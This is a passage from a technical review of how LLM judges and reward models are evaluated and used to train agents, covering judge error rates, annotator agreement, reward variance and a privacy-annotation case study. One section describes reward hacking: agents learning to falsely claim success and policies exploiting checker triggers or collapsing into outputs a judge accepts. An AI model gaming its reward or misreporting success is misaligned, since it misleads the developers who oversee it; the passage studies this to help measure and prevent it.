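| Judge | Underlying model | False positives, in-house labels | False negatives, in-house labels | False positives, Browserbase labels | False negatives, Browserbase labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
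| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The paper's abstract contrasts the verifier's near-zero false positive rate with rates of at least 45% for WebVoyager and 22% for WebJudge. On the in-house labels, most of this difference comes from the newer model, since switching the older judges to GPT-5.2 cut their rates to 10% and 7%. The verifier's design also seems to help. With the same model, the verifier accepted fewer failed runs than either older judge, and on the in-house set it also rejected fewer successful ones. But it still rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

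The choice of judge can greatly change how capable an agent appears. On the WebVoyager benchmark, Fara-7B had a success rate of 74.6% according to WebVoyager's own judge, but 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier.

### How the labels favoured the Universal Verifier

Scores on both sets of labels probably overstate the Universal Verifier's accuracy. Its main designer ran 32 experiments over three weeks and used agreement with the in-house labels to decide what to change, so the final score on those labels partly reflects tuning to these 140 runs. The set is also small. The reported rates suggest that it contains 59 failed runs, and even a judge that correctly rejected all 59 could have an underlying false-positive rate of up to 5%.

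The Browserbase annotators labelled each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's scores and reasons. The table uses the later labels. Against the earlier, independent labels, the verifier rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators had accepted, and its kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.63 against the later labels. Two annotators working independently agreed at a kappa of 0.57. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with one another therefore holds for outcomes only if the annotators have already seen the verifier's verdict.

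The annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Many of these changes were probably corrections. For example, one annotator had accepted a run in which the agent was supposed to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the results. The annotator also admitted to sometimes filling gaps in the evidence by assuming what was probably true.

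But people may also defer to a detailed, confident explanation when it's wrong. Researchers could measure how often this happens by showing annotators some deliberately false verdicts and counting how many they accept. The procedure also disadvantages the older judges, because the annotators didn't see WebVoyager's or WebJudge's reasons before settling on their labels.

### How the test sets compare

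*AgentRewardBench* (2025), by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, is the largest of these test sets, with 1,302 runs by web agents. According to Rosset and colleagues' summary, the benchmark's expert annotators agreed with one another 89.3% of the time, and no LLM judge had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge labelled successful were failures.

The high agreement may partly reflect easy cases. In 707 of the runs, the agent ran out of steps, and the annotators marked 94% of those as failures. One of Rosset's experts reviewed 30 runs that the annotators had marked as successes and rejected 8. Because the sample is so small, the share of all such runs that the expert would reject could be from 14% to 44%. Some of the 8 rejections may reflect stricter guidelines rather than annotator mistakes, so annotators can agree closely under one set of rules and still produce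 labels that another team would reject.

Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues reduced the human labelling work for *Counsel* (2026) by having LLM judges first examine each step of 225 runs by customer-service and coding agents and mark possible errors. Three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, then checked the 1,131 possible errors. This took 20 minutes per customer-service run and 30 minutes per coding run, or roughly 80 hours for one pass through the dataset. By comparison, *Counsel* cites an estimate of about two hours to annotate a run on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering.

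The saving means that nobody looked for errors that all the judges had missed. *Counsel* can therefore show how often a judge's criticisms are justified, but not what share of the errors it finds, so a judge that marked only the single most obvious error in the dataset would get a perfect score.

| Test set | Labelled material | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | 1,302 trajectories | Experts | 89.3% |
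| *OSReward* | 1,019 trajectories | Graduate students, then senior reviewers | 83.3% before review |
| *CUARewardBench* | 272 trajectories and 346 steps | Experts | – |
| CUAVerifierBench | 246 trajectories | In-house experts and hired annotators | 79.6% on outcome, 72.8% on process |
| *Counsel* | 1,131 marked errors in 225 trajectories | Data scientists | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 |

The alpha of 0.78 for *Counsel* comes from the 15 trajectories that all three annotators labelled. Each of the other trajectories had a single annotator, and a senior annotator reviewed some of the work. Annotators marked about five errors per trajectory, so the alpha is based on roughly 75 errors, many of them from the same trajectories.

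### What people agree on

People agree fairly well on whether an agent completed its task. In the Browserbase data, two independent annotators agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.57) and on the quality of the process 72.8% of the time (kappa 0.45). Converting their rubric scores into pass or fail at the 0.8 threshold gave lower agreement, 68.9% (kappa 0.36). The 72.8% agreement on process is close to the 72.6% rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed on the better answer.

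This comparison covers only 103 runs. The annotators disagreed on 21 outcomes and 28 process labels, and a difference of seven could easily be due to chance. Seeing the verifier's reasons raised agreement on outcomes slightly, but the annotators still disagreed on 28 process labels. This suggests that they disagreed about process because they had different standards, not because they had overlooked something.

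Single steps are even harder to judge than whole trajectories. Lin and colleagues labelled a step good if it made success more likely and bad if it made success less likely. They left out most redundant steps because annotators couldn't identify them reliably. The best single judge was right on 67.9% of the remaining steps, compared with 82.0% for whole trajectories. Some of this gap arises because they looked for bad steps that seemed reasonable and good steps that weren't obvious.

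The cause of a failure is also difficult to identify. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent trajectories generated with language models, about half of them unsafe. Each unsafe trajectory has three further labels: where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong, and what harm resulted. Five reviewers checked the whole dataset and corrected 5 of the 1,000 safe-or-unsafe labels, but 165 (11%) of the 1,491 finer ones. These 165 corrections affected 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories.

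The reviewers started from existing labels, so they probably accepted some that they would not have chosen independently. The finer labels also have 8 to 14 possible values, so there are more ways to get them wrong. Still, many trajectories have several plausible causes, and the guidelines told annotators to choose the most central one. Models were far less accurate on these finer labels than on the basic verdict of safe or unsafe. GPT-5.4 classified 73.7% of trajectories correctly on the basic verdict, but identified the source of the risk in only 33.6% of the unsafe ones and the agent's mistake in only 13.5%.

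*Counsel* reports a similar pattern. Its annotators found that judges marked a real error 75% of the time but also explained it correctly only 49% of the time. A developer who trains on a judge's written criticism therefore needs to test whether the explanations are correct, as well as whether the errors are real.

### Sampling error and wrong labels

Suppose a judge agrees with 154 out of 200 human labels, or 77%. The 95% margin of error is

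1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 200) = 0.058

or about 6 percentage points, so the judge's true rate of agreement is probably between 71% and 83%. Cutting the margin in half takes four times as many labels. At 47 minutes per trajectory, as in *OSReward*, 200 labels take about 157 hours and 800 take about 627.

Small test sets are a poor way to rank good judges. On the hard set in *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 judged seven more trajectories correctly than GPT-5.5. Because both models judged the same trajectories, the comparison depends only on those that one judged correctly and the other didn't. A lead of seven would be statistically significant only if there were at most about a dozen of these. But re-running a single judge changes 6% to 9% of its verdicts, or 17 to 26 trajectories in a set of this size, and two different models probably disagree at least as often, so the test doesn't establish which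 is better.

Wrong labels also lower a judge's measured accuracy, as the previous section showed for single and majority labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, independently of the judge's own errors, a judge that is right 90% of the time appears to have an accuracy of only

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A developer who knows the labels' error rate can work backwards:

true accuracy = (0.74 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.90

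Dividing by 0.6 also enlarges the sampling error. With 200 labels, the margin grows from about 6 points to about 10.

This correction fails if the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that both tend to believe an agent's false claims of success, and that every trajectory the judge gets wrong also has a wrong label. The judge and the labels then agree on the 80% of trajectories with correct labels and on another 10% where both are wrong. The apparent accuracy is 90%, which the correction would raise to an impossible 117%. A worse judge that repeated all of the annotators' mistakes would be right only 80% of the time but would score 100%, and so would rank above the better judge.

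Annotators and judges may well make the same mistakes. Many of the hard trajectories in *OSReward* look like successful runs, and they misled some annotators as well as the judges. The Browserbase annotators also accepted many runs that they later decided had failed. Adding annotators doesn't help much if they all trust the agent's closing message.

A check on the final state of the environment can catch some of these errors, because it doesn't depend on the agent's account. τ-bench, the customer-service test used in *Counsel*, compares the final database with the state it should be in. Automated checks also make mistakes. DA-Code, the coding test in *Counsel*, marked one agent's correct averages as wrong because the agent had rounded them to two decimal places, which the task didn't forbid. An annotator would be unlikely to make that mistake, so a limited budget for expert review is well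 spent on cases where the check and the annotator disagree.

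## Experiments that train policies on reward models of different accuracy

Researchers test whether a more accurate reward model produces a better-behaved agent by training policies on reward models of different accuracy and comparing the results.

### Two direct tests from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 105,000 comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They then optimized one policy against each reward model. No people judged the policies. Each reward model took a turn as the gold standard while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. Accuracy was the share of RewardBench comparisons on which the two models agreed. The measure of success was

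share of possible gain = gain in gold reward when training on the proxy / gain in gold reward when training on the gold model

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 with best-of-1,280 and 0.61 with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Correlations of this size would still be useful for choosing between a good reward model and a bad one, though the paper describes the link as weak. They help less when reward models have similar accuracy, because such models often produced policies of quite different quality.

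The PPO figure is also uncertain. An appendix gives 0.48 for what appear to be the same reward models and settings, and the 90 pairs come from only ten reward models and ten policies.

In another appendix, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on different amounts of data, from a tenth of the training set to all of it. This comes closer to a developer's decision about buying more labels. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results clearly less well for these models than for reward models of different sizes. The researchers suspect that the ten models' accuracies were too similar to be informative.

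How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the test pairs. The best predictor of PPO results was accuracy on pairs of a top-ranked and a middling answer, while for best-of-N it was accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so more of the training depends on comparisons between good and very good answers.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate ones. This held for reward models that judged relevance, factuality and completeness. They trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They saved reward models at many points during training to get a range of accuracies, such as 49% to 69% for judging relevance, and then ran PPO with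 these models.

The evidence for this paradox is weak. Three other reward models scored the policies. Their accuracies (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) were barely higher than those of the best reward models used for training (69%, 77% and 70%), so scoring errors may have determined which policy ranked first. The researchers also searched many combinations of accuracy and training length for the highest score. Most of those combinations lie in the middle of the range, so the highest score would probably have come from there even if accuracy had no effect.

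Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models helped because their rewards varied more, which encouraged the policy to explore. In their results for the smallest T5, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate model for relevance and completeness, but less varied scores for factuality.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

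*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also focuses on variation in rewards. Reward variance reflects the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. For a given prompt, it is the average squared distance between the scores of the current policy's outputs and their mean. Reward variance is low if the policy's typical outputs all get nearly the same score.

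Their main theorem covers policies trained in small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises the average score fastest. It gives a minimum for the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount:

time ≥ constant × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the reward model is. The proof starts from an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

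The client email shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent writes drafts A, B and C a third of the time each and almost never writes D. Model P ranks all six pairs correctly, while model Q gets one pair wrong:

| Draft | True reward | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Keeps the appointment private | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B. Mentions a medical appointment | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.0 |
| C. Mentions an oncology appointment | 0.0 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
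| D. Insults the client | −1.0 | −1.00 | −1.0 |

In the simplest kind of policy, each draft has its own adjustable weight, and a training step changes that weight in proportion to

probability of the draft × (its score − the average score)

For draft A, this is 1/3 × 0.01 = 0.0033 with model P and 1/3 × 0.63 = 0.21 with model Q. Model Q pushes the agent towards A about 63 times as hard, and the true reward starts rising 45 times as fast, even though model Q ranks B and C in the wrong order. Model P uses nearly its whole range to separate insults from everything else, which this agent doesn't need to learn. For an agent that often insulted clients, model P would be much better. Razin and colleagues prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy being trained.

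With best-of-N, the small gaps between model P's scores do no harm, because only the order of the scores matters. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

A developer could multiply model P's scores by 50 or raise the learning rate. That would work in this example, but a real reward model's scores also contain small errors, which would grow by the same factor. Some algorithms rescale the scores automatically. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for instance, compares the scores of several outputs for the same prompt and divides the differences by the scores' standard deviation. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold in practice with GRPO.

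### Tests of reward variance

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model called ArmoRM as the gold standard and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. They trained five reward models on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. In one, all the comparisons were on-policy, meaning that the policy itself had written the outputs. In the others, some or all of the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, whose outputs other models wrote. They built a sixth model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order:

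| Training signal | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's outputs | Accuracy, UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

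The policy trained on the perfectly accurate model, which had small gaps between its rewards, improved significantly more slowly than policies trained on less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the imperfect models even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. With longer training, policies trained on imperfect models levelled off sooner, and over-optimization could make them worse. Reward variance therefore mainly affects how fast a policy learns, while accuracy has more influence on how much it can improve.

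After one pass of training, the rise in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative correlations are weak evidence about the reward models that developers normally train. The calculation appears to cover only six models, and ranking the five ordinary ones by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the policy's outputs. Only the sixth, an artificial model that the researchers designed to separate the two measures, breaks this pattern. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy on other models' outputs can be misleading, but it doesn't show how much more a developer would learn from variance after measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs.

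A second experiment used four public reward models with several policies, and the best reward model varied from one policy to another. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) but the highest reward variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but the gold reward did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate.

### The useful signal in a pass-or-fail verdict

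Many agents learn from a verdict of pass or fail, which an LLM judge or a program supplies after each run. Let s be the agent's true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that it accepts. With a reward of 1 for each accepted run and 0 for the rest, the average reward is

E[reward] = s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × s

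The first term, FPR, doesn't depend on how well the agent does, so it gives no reason to prefer one behaviour over another. The useful signal is the slope, TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts don't depend on what happened, however accurate that judge is on an unbalanced test set. If the slope is negative, failure earns more reward on average than success.

Judges' slopes differ widely on the hard trajectories in *OSReward*, where experienced reviewers had to settle most of the labels. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69.8% of the successful runs and 30.3% of the failed ones, so its slope is 0.698 − 0.303 = 0.40. If an agent's success rate on such tasks rose from 20% to 30%, its average reward would rise by 4 points instead of 10. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.8% of the successful runs and 98.5% of the failed ones, so its slope is 0.988 − 0.985 = 0.003. The same improvement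 would raise the average reward by 0.03 points, far too little for an agent to learn from. On the full set, Qwen3-VL-30B's slope is 0.46, so it could still teach an agent to avoid obvious failures.

If both kinds of error have the same rate ρ, the slope is 1 − 2ρ, which is also the factor by which random flips weaken preference labels. A slope of 0.40 is therefore like a flip rate of 30%, which requires about six times as much data as labels without flips.

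### Training runs with a known error rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this slope means for GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives successes an average advantage over failures of

(TPR − FPR) / standard deviation of the reward

In their theory, a positive slope always leads to learning, a slope of zero leads nowhere, and a negative slope makes the policy worse. To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the results of the unit tests at chosen rates. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems at the start. The table gives the averages of five runs:

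| TPR − FPR | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The experiment clearly shows the turning point at zero. The paper's title refers to a second prediction, that noise affects only how fast a policy learns and not its final success rate. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish this, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the noisy runs were still behind. Their theory also makes an exception for training with a KL penalty, where noisier verdicts lower the final success rate too.

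The two rows with a slope of 0.3 show that false positives did more damage than false negatives. This follows from the formula above. At a success rate of 12.8%, a judge that accepts all successes and 70% of failures produces rewards with a standard deviation of 0.44. A judge that rejects all failures and 70% of successes produces rewards with a standard deviation of 0.19, so it gives successes about 2.3 times the advantage. For agents that fail most of the time, this favours a strict judge over a lenient one with the same slope, but most of the judges in *OSReward* are lenient.

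Developers can estimate both error rates with a modest number of human labels. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) does so using a small calibration set with equal numbers of successes and failures, then adjusts training for the estimated rates. With one reward model on a set of programming problems, this raised accuracy modestly, from 9.0% to 10.5% for a small Qwen model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for a small Llama model. The method applies the same two error rates to all outputs.

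### When the agent learns to produce false successes

The derivation assumes that TPR and FPR stay fixed during training. This is true when an experimenter flips results at random. In general, though, FPR is an average over the kinds of failure the agent currently produces, so it can change as training changes the mix of failures.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successful runs, 10% of failures in which the agent admits that it couldn't finish, and 95% of failures in which the agent claims success. At first, the agent falsely claims success in one failure out of ten, so FPR is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185 and the slope (TPR − FPR) is high, at 0.715. But a false claim receives an average reward of 0.95, while a real success receives only 0.90. If training makes the agent claim success in every failed run, FPR rises to 0.95 and the slope falls to −0.05. Testing the judge against human labels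 before training would have revealed this risk only if someone had looked at false claims separately.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one of these studies, Egashira and colleagues trained policies on arithmetic problems with a checker that also accepted wrong answers if they had a certain feature. When the feature was the word "python", the success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the feature was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, the success rate levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

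Real judges have similar weaknesses. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, 94% of the outputs from a policy trained on an LLM judge ended up being just the phrase "Thought Process:". Li and colleagues trained ten policies on a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics answers. Five collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

Policies tolerate random errors much better. When the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. This tolerance depends on the model. A Llama model collapsed at a flip rate of 30%, where the slope is still 0.40.

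A judge's accuracy only roughly predicts how well the trained policy will perform. In one study in the survey, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. A judge that is right 81% of the time would usually still give clearly higher rewards to better answers on average, so random errors alone probably don't explain the decline. In another study, a far more accurate checker improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

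Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, so improvement in a Qwen model is weak evidence that the reward was informative. Most of the tasks were also short mathematics problems, so the results may not apply to long agent runs.

### Two software judges that looked alike

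*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a training study of judges for agents, although Gupta and Joshi write that no such studies exist yet. Its reward models read the full record of a software agent's attempt to fix a bug and estimate the probability that the fix works. Their training labels came from running tests, not from people.

Two early versions of the verifier, A and B, seemed equally good at picking the best of several attempts. A raised the share of solved problems by 4.7 percentage points and B by 4.5. But when each was used as the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent improved smoothly with A, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

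Shum and colleagues point to two differences between A and B. AUC, the chance that a random successful run scores higher than a random failed one, was 0.095 higher for A. Calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual rate, was about three times as large for B. Picking the best attempt depends only on which run scores highest, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every run.

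This explanation is plausible, but one pair of verifiers can't show which property mattered, because A was better on both. Wen and colleagues found almost no link between calibration error and the quality of PPO policies (a rank correlation of 0.06), but they measured calibration on the probability that one answer beats another, so the two findings don't directly conflict. Some calibration error is also harmless. If a judge's probabilities were all 0.2 too low, the differences between runs would stay the same, and an algorithm that only compares attempts at the same task would learn the same thing.

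Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all runs on 500 tasks together, so a verifier can get a good AUC partly by scoring runs on easy tasks higher. That doesn't help it distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. On one agent's runs, an older verifier had an AUC of 0.776 and the finished SWE-RM had 0.783, but picking the highest-scored of 32 attempts solved 51.2% of problems with the older verifier and 62.0% with SWE-RM.

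The benefit of choosing the best of N attempts, the usual test, levelled off at about 25,000 training examples, while separation and calibration improved up to 100,000. The calibration error with 500 examples was 0.481, seven times as large as with 100,000. A developer who looked only at best-of-N results might therefore stop collecting labels too early for reinforcement learning.

In the final experiment, the reward was SWE-RM's score, plus 1 if the tests passed and minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. The trained agent solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on tests alone. On Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, agents scored 32.5% with the combined reward and 31.3% with SWE-RM alone. They scored 15.0% with a poorly calibrated reward model that was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best attempt.

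### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked their benchmark against both uses of a reward model. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25% on those. They tested 113 reward models by having each choose among 16 answers to questions about mathematics, code, facts and instructions. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

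Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies on 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce weaker policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. This may be partly because the researchers reported each policy at its best point in training. That hides any later decline from over-optimization, where the more accurate reward models might have had an advantage.

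Some top-scoring reward models produced clearly worse policies. These reward models had a different base model from the policy's or different training prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well but reinforcement learning results poorly. Preference Proxy Evaluations, by Frick and colleagues (2024), takes a more direct approach by including policies trained with RLHF in its validation.

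Benchmarks of personal preferences are no better at predicting how policies will rank. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares the rankings of reward models on three such benchmarks with the rankings of policies trained on those models with PPO. The rank correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and, for the paper's own benchmark, 0.37. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

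### What to measure besides accuracy

Accuracy on a good benchmark is a reasonable guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, it can rule out poor reward models but is little help in choosing among decent ones. The best-supported additional check is accuracy on the current policy's outputs for the training prompts. Reward variance on those outputs can be measured without labels, using only the reward model's scores. Low variance can indicate that the policy will learn slowly, but high variance is a good sign only if the scores are also accurate.

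For pass-or-fail judges, TPR − FPR is more informative than accuracy, particularly on hard tasks, but estimating it requires enough labels for both successful and failed runs. If a judge accepts 90 of 100 successful runs and 10 of 100 failed runs, its TPR − FPR is 0.80, with a margin of error of about 0.08. For judges that give a score, the natural equivalent is AUC within each task. The evidence for calibration is weaker because it comes mainly from Shum's comparisons, where calibration and AUC changed together.

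None of these measurements stays valid as the policy changes, so a developer should reserve some of the human labeling for checks during training. It is most useful to check runs the judge has just accepted, because if the agent has learned to produce false successes, they will appear there first.

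## A worked case: training agents on 3,516 human privacy annotations

Few studies cover the whole process from collecting human labels to training an agent. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber and colleagues collected labels, measured how often annotators agreed, trained reward models on the labels, tested those models on held-out comparisons, and then used the models to train agents.

### What the annotators judged

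The dataset has 1,350 tasks, each with two messages that language models wrote. In one task, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of the households that need emergency rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. Message A gives exactly that. Message B adds notes from a medical screening, such as the arm measurements of malnourished children. All three annotators preferred A, and one explained that A completed the task without exposing health data.

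Language models wrote the scenarios too, because collecting real private messages would invade people's privacy. The models kept producing medical scenarios, so the researchers capped each subject at a quarter of the dataset. They also selected scenarios in which current models leak private information, so leak rates on these tasks are probably higher than in everyday use.

The 599 annotators came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. They had university degrees, spoke fluent English and lived in more than 20 countries. Each judged six pairs and earned £10 an hour. If each annotation took five minutes, the dataset took 293 hours and cost about £2,900 in wages.

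Annotators saw the two messages, the user's instruction and a short story describing the situation, but not the agent's stored memories or the results of its tool calls. They ticked boxes for leaks and omissions, described each problem, gave their preference on a five-point scale and explained it in at least 12 words.

The interface warned annotators who spent less than 90 seconds on a pair or contradicted themselves, for instance by preferring the only message they had marked as leaking. After they submitted their first answers, it showed them a language model's list of differences between the messages and let them revise their answers. The list gave no verdict, so it was less likely to sway them than the judge's scores and reasons that Rosset and colleagues showed their annotators. Another language model then checked every explanation against the ticked boxes. The researchers reviewed the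 weakest explanations and removed some annotators' work.

### Why agreement on omissions was so low

Two annotators made the same choice between A, B and a tie 78.1% of the time (kappa 0.61). This agreement is higher than in most of the chatbot datasets described earlier, perhaps partly because annotators were instructed to put privacy first. They therefore did not have to decide for themselves how to weigh a leak against an omission.

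As noted earlier, the leak and omission labels had similar raw agreement (78.4% and 75.8%) but very different kappas (0.56 and 0.12). Annotators marked leaks in about 57.6% of messages and omissions in only 16.5%. From these figures, it's possible to work out what happened when two people judged the same message, per 1,000 cases:

| Problem | Both marked it | Only one marked it | Neither marked it |
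|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 468 | 216 | 316 |
| Omission | 44 | 242 | 714 |

Most of the agreement on omissions comes from messages where both annotators left the box unticked. If annotators had marked omissions in half of all messages and agreed just as often, kappa would have been 0.52. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judging whether dogs were fit for breeding agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because just one of those agreements was an "unfit" verdict. When the researchers rebalanced the agreed cases between the two verdicts and kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

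They recommend also reporting agreement on the rare label by itself:

2 × both marked / (2 × both marked + only one marked)

In *PrivacyAlign*, when one annotator marked an omission, a second annotator marked one in the same message only 27% of the time (88/330), not much more than the 16.5% expected by chance. For leaks, the figure was 81%. Rarity lowers kappa for omissions, but the labels are also unreliable, so a developer has little to gain from treating a single omission mark as the truth.

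### Two ways to turn the labels into a reward

Tamber and colleagues trained three small open models as agents: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. They built two rewards from the human labels.

One was a generative reward model, which takes a task and two messages, A and B, and generates a line of reasoning, a judgment of whether each message leaks, and a preference score from −2 (A is clearly better) to +2 (B is clearly better). The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning to match the annotators. If three annotators answered "clearly A", "slightly A" and "tie", the target score was the average of −2, −1 and 0, which is −1. For leaks, the target was the share of annotators who had marked one. Averaging hides some disagreement, because two annotators who clearly prefer opposite messages produce the same target as two who see a tie. The researchers excluded the omission labels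 from the targets because they considered them too sparse to learn from.

The other reward, which Tamber and colleagues call an annotation-conditioned reward, used a judge with no additional training. The judge's prompt contained the task, the agent's earlier tool calls, two messages that people had annotated, every annotator's marks and written reasons, and two new messages to compare. It also included an instruction to treat the annotations as guidance, since annotators may disagree or miss things. The judge was a frozen copy of the model in training, so the agent couldn't be learning from a more capable model.

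Training worked the same way with both rewards. The agent wrote four messages for each task, and the reward source compared all six pairs. Each message's reward was its score from these comparisons minus the average score of the four messages.

The researchers used a small KL penalty and a length penalty, which discouraged the agent from avoiding leaks by writing almost nothing. For example, if the two annotated messages averaged 120 words, any new message under 60 words would lose points, up to a maximum of 4. A 30-word message would lose 2.

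### Reward models with equal accuracy

The researchers tested the reward models on 200 held-out pairs. They then measured how many of each agent's messages on the same 200 tasks leaked, omitted something relevant, or did neither. They call a message that does neither clean. The table shows the agents before and after training with the generative reward model:

| Agent | Reward model's accuracy | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
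|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0% | 63.0% → 35.1% | 49.4% → 60.1% | 18.9% → 25.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 74.6% → 46.8% | 41.2% → 59.3% | 13.3% → 18.4% |
| Nemotron | 83.0% | 56.1% → 27.8% | 53.4% → 62.4% | 19.1% → 26.1% |

The two Qwen reward models were equally accurate, but one agent ended with 25.8% clean messages and the other with 18.4%. Most of that gap existed before training, and the gains of 6.9 and 5.1 points are too close to tell apart with 200 tasks. Leaks fell by almost the same amount, 27.9 and 27.8 points, but omissions rose by 10.7 points for one agent and 18.1 for the other. The reward models' accuracy on the annotators' choices did not predict this difference.

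Nemotron's more accurate reward model didn't produce a visibly better result either. The Nemotron agent's clean rate rose by 7.0 points, about the same as for Qwen3-4B. When the researchers tested the agents with a prompt that also told them not to share inappropriate private information, the gains were 3.8, 5.2 and 1.4 points, and the agent with the most accurate reward model gained the least. Three agents are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the earlier finding that accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among decent reward models. Very low accuracy did matter, since using an untrained model as the reward made the agent worse. The same three models had accuracies of 43% to 52% before they were trained as reward models.

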